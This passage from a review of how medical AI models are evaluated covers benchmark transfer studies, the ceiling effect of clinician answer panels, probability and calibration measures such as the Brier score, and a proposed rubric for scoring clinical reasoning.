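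Comparing the last two columns of the table from Alaa and colleagues shows that, for four of the seven models, a correct MedQA answer goes with a gain of roughly 27 to 36 points on similar patients. For GPT-4 the gain is about three points. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct benchmark answer does not strongly predict success with patients because they see little improvement between the third and fourth columns, but the third column already includes the patients in the fourth.

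The table better supports the paper's other conclusion, that MedQA scores are almost no help in ranking these models on real cases. The Spearman correlation is close to zero. However, the study covers only seven models, all of them old. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and the doctor's own plan served as the correct answer. Still, the transfer argument needs studies like this, and few researchers have done one.

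Alaa and colleagues propose making such studies routine. Each hospital would test how well public benchmark scores predict performance on its own records and publish the result, without sharing any patient data. Researchers could then rank benchmarks as they now rank models. A hospital able to do this could skip the benchmark and test the models on its records directly, but Alaa and colleagues reply that most researchers cannot get such records, so a public benchmark checked by hospitals would still help everyone else.

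### What a pass allows

Examiners set the pass mark for a licensing exam expecting that graduates who pass will usually work under senior doctors, who notice what the exam missed. Teachers have already watched these graduates with patients for years. A model with the same score has neither safeguard unless the hospital provides one, and if thousands of clinics use the same model, a weakness in it affects all of them.

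The score therefore cannot justify the same decision. *Position*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML on whether benchmarks measure readiness for clinical use, argues that researchers should use benchmarks to find promising models and never to justify deploying them. It notes that some health AI systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the press release for the *Science* study too optimistic because the model had only given second opinions on the diagnosis.

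### When the panel is the ceiling

A script concordance test gives credit for agreeing with a panel of clinicians. This makes sense when the examinee is a student who knows less than the panel, but an examinee who knows more loses credit whenever the panel is wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) included a statistical exercise about a hypothetical test, in which the correct probability of disease after a positive result was 2%. At least three-quarters of the 553 clinicians answered 95% or more, while GPT-4 answered 2%. If those clinicians formed a reference panel, most would mark +2, "certain or almost certain". An examinee who worked out the right answer would mark +1, because the positive result makes the disease more likely but still improbable, and would get little credit.

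Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, address a related problem, that experts who disagree make it hard to tell good examinees from bad ones. They treat each judgement as the toss of a biased coin. If three of five doctors see a finding, they assume that another doctor has a 60% chance of siding with the majority. The expected accuracy of that doctor is then

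expected accuracy = share of the panel that chose the majority answer

A doctor facing 100 such cases has about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If nine in ten doctors agree on each case, the chance is 99%. Someone who guesses between two answers would average 50% on both sets, so on the first set a guesser scores nearly as well as a doctor.

Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists provided the answer key, and three others took the same test as the models. The table shows accuracy at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

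| Vote of the five | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The model trails by five points where the panel is split and by 26 where it is unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases and experts. They also say that a third expert who settles a dispute between two others only adds one more opinion. This criticism applies to *ER-Reason*, where a third physician decided almost half the answer key.

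Their most striking example is weaker evidence. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 seemed to match the radiologists overall, scoring 0.66 against their 0.68 on F1, which falls with both missed findings and false alarms. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, it scored 0.35 against their 0.70. But only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so two or three mistakes could produce much of the gap.

The recommendation also seems to contradict Charlin and colleagues, who found that the script concordance questions with the most varied panel answers separated students from doctors best. The formats explain part of the difference. With two possible answers and a panel split 3 to 2, an expert scores 60% and a guesser 50%. The gap can be wider on a five-point scale, even when the panel is moderately divided. In the earlier example of a panel divided among 0, +1 and +2, a panel member averages 0.78 and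 a guesser 0.38, because −2 and −1 earn nothing. McCoy's 750 questions would be good for testing this, by comparing the models' deficit on questions with narrow and wide spreads of panel answers.

Grouping cases by agreement reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the ceiling. The clinicians in the hypothetical test question strongly agreed on a wrong answer, so the question would have gone into the most trusted group.

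### Probabilities that research can check

A test doesn't need a panel if its right answers come from another source. For example, five primary care cases have reference values from published research. Rodman and colleagues ran each case through GPT-4 100 times and compared its median estimates with those clinicians had given in an earlier survey. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview.

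| Case | Published research | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive test | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive test | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Heart disease, before | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Heart disease, after a positive test | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary infection, before | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
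| Urinary infection, after a positive test | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' in every case, both before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, it was better in two cases, about equal in two and worse in one. In the urinary case, the patient had bacteria in the urine but no infection, and the question wrongly called it an infection. Some clinicians noticed the mistake, but GPT-4 didn't.

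In the heart disease case, GPT-4's starting estimate was good, but moving from 3% to 69% after the positive test implies a likelihood ratio of about 72. The ratio is about 21 using the clinicians' medians and about 3 using the midpoints of the published ranges. GPT-4 therefore overweighted the finding more than the clinicians did, although its final estimate was almost the same as theirs. A script concordance test would probably have missed this error, because GPT-4 and the clinicians would both have marked the finding as strong evidence and the model would have earned full credit for agreeing with the panel.

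Five simple cases are a small sample, and the survey's results were published in 2021, so GPT-4's training data could have included them. The format is also limited because research supplies reference values for only a small part of medicine, mostly common tests for common diseases.

### Stated confidence against accuracy

Measuring calibration doesn't require a panel either when the question has a definite answer. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better.

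| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 |
| B | 50% | 50% | (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25 |
| C | 90% | 20% | (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated because it is right half the time, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to trust. McKinney and colleagues note that the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

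*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions, made up of 655 originals and two rewordings of each. The models' confidence poorly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, averaging 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The largest gap for any model was 5.9 points, for Llama 3 70B. Weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of its answers right with an average confidence of about 75%, while GPT-4o was underconfident, with 73.8% accuracy and 63% confidence.

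*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares a model's stated confidence with the probability it already computes for the answer letter it chooses. The study tested nine models on 2,522 MedQA questions. It measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stated confidence scored from 0.51 to 0.70, and the letter's probability scored from 0.71 to 0.87.

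On an easy exam, a low Brier score can come almost entirely from accuracy. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10, and GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. A model with the same accuracy that stated 89% confidence every time would score 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10. The probability a model assigns to an answer letter is also a different quantity from the chance that a patient has a disease. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* makes this point in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

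The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Results from 2026 are mixed. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found no prompting method that consistently improved calibration in small models answering questions about medical images. Asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers did work better than asking for a confidence figure. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), small models could not separate right answers from wrong ones on multi-step reasoning questions, even after calibration training. Larger models have done better. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lowered their confidence when they made dangerous triage errors, and the 2025 reasoning models were generally better calibrated than their predecessors on M-ARC.

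*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* checks predictions against what happened to patients. A ChatGPT model and two intensive-care specialists estimated which patients with a burst brain aneurysm would later lose blood flow to part of the brain. The model met the study's standard for being no worse than the specialists in all three phases of care. However, the model gave percentages, while the specialists chose among four categories. When the researchers converted the model's percentages to those categories, it no longer met the standard in the first phase, so some of its apparent skill may have come from the finer scale. The model's stated confidence also did not reliably indicate its accuracy.

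### A rubric for expressed reasoning

Outcomes and reference probabilities can be used to check a model's estimate, but not whether it asked the right questions or explained its plan. Jiang and colleagues propose a rubric to assess these skills, posted in September 2026 and revised in October. Clinicians would score a model's free-text response from 1 to 5 on up to seven domains: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnosis, handling of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Jiang and colleagues drew on script concordance tests for uncertainty, key-feature problems for the reasoning process and OSCEs for communication.

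Several of its rules address known faults in those exams. For updating on new evidence, a model scores 1 if it revises its estimate in the wrong direction or not at all, 3 if it revises in the right direction without considering the strength of the evidence or the starting probability, and 5 if it considers both. The model never has to choose between +1 and +2. A model that fails to ask an essential question can score at most 2 for seeking information, however many other questions it asks, so asking everything is no longer rewarded. If a simulated patient wrongly withholds an answer, the marker records the error as the simulator's, not the model's. A dangerous action raises a separate flag that good marks elsewhere cannot cancel. Student B in the key-feature example, who scored 0.75 despite a potentially fatal examination, would have received this flag.

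Jiang and colleagues also treat a score only as a judgement about one response to one case and prompt, not as evidence of the model's internal process, its general competence or any benefit to patients. This avoids the weakest step in the transfer argument. But clinicians still have to write the key for each case, so a model can lose marks for an answer that is better than theirs.

Nobody has yet tested whether different markers would give the same scores. Jiang and colleagues report that a similar tool for human trainees reached only fair-to-good agreement on its reasoning scores, even with trained examiners. They suggest a pilot on 10 to 20 vignettes with expert marking before any large study.
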